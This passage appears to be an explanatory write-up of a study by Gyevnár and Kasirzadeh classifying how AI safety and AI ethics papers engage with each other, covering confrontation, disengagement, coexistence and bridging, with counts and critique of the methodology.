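| Radical confrontation: trying to discredit the other side | Arguing that fears of losing control assume abilities that real systems often lack | 32 |
| Disengagement: not discussing the other side's concerns | Answering a question about the dispute by saying that researchers should get on with technical work | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence: working side by side on separate agendas | A joint project in which one team handles fairness and another alignment, and nobody asks how the two affect each other | 72 |
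| Critical bridging: working on shared problems while stating the disagreements openly | Using a safety technique for training a model on human preferences to study whose values the model should follow | 59 |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see some use in all four approaches. Confrontation can expose assumptions that colleagues leave unchallenged out of politeness, and disengagement lets people finish their work. Coexistence, which resembles the agreements without shared foundations that Stix and Maas had proposed, helps rival groups present a united front to regulators. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer bridging for problems that neither field can solve alone. For instance, some methods for stopping a language model from producing toxic text also bias it against marginalised groups, which a safety team that measured only toxicity would miss.

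Disengagement accounts for 95.4 per cent of the papers, but this is weaker evidence of a quarrel than it seems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, yet they also count papers whose authors had no reason to mention the other field. Someone who studies how robots can explore a room safely, for example, does not have to discuss racial bias in lending.

A language model did the sorting, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 of its decisions. At first, their scores agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement became substantial after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their scores, so the final agreement isn't independent confirmation of the model's sorting.

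Of the 32 confrontational papers, 26 are from AI ethics, which supports Häggström's impression that calls for the other side to be quiet come mostly from that field. But those 26 are only about 1.5 per cent of the ethics papers, so confrontational critics are not typical of their colleagues. Häggström gave an example of how such disputes get worse. Hinton had said that digital intelligence was a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination, but had added that these "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, two of the best-known critics of AI safety, left out the addition when they quoted him in 2024. Häggström called the cut malicious. He could not know their motive, but the cut did make Hinton look indifferent to harms that he wanted people to confront.

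Research that bridges the two fields has so far dealt mainly with values. About 31 per cent of the bridging papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10 per cent of the disengaged ones. None of the 59 bridging papers deals with making systems robust against attack, although 20 per cent of the disengaged papers do. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not study how funding affects the two fields, but suggested that money may be one of the main causes of confrontation. Joint research would not settle any conflict over funding.
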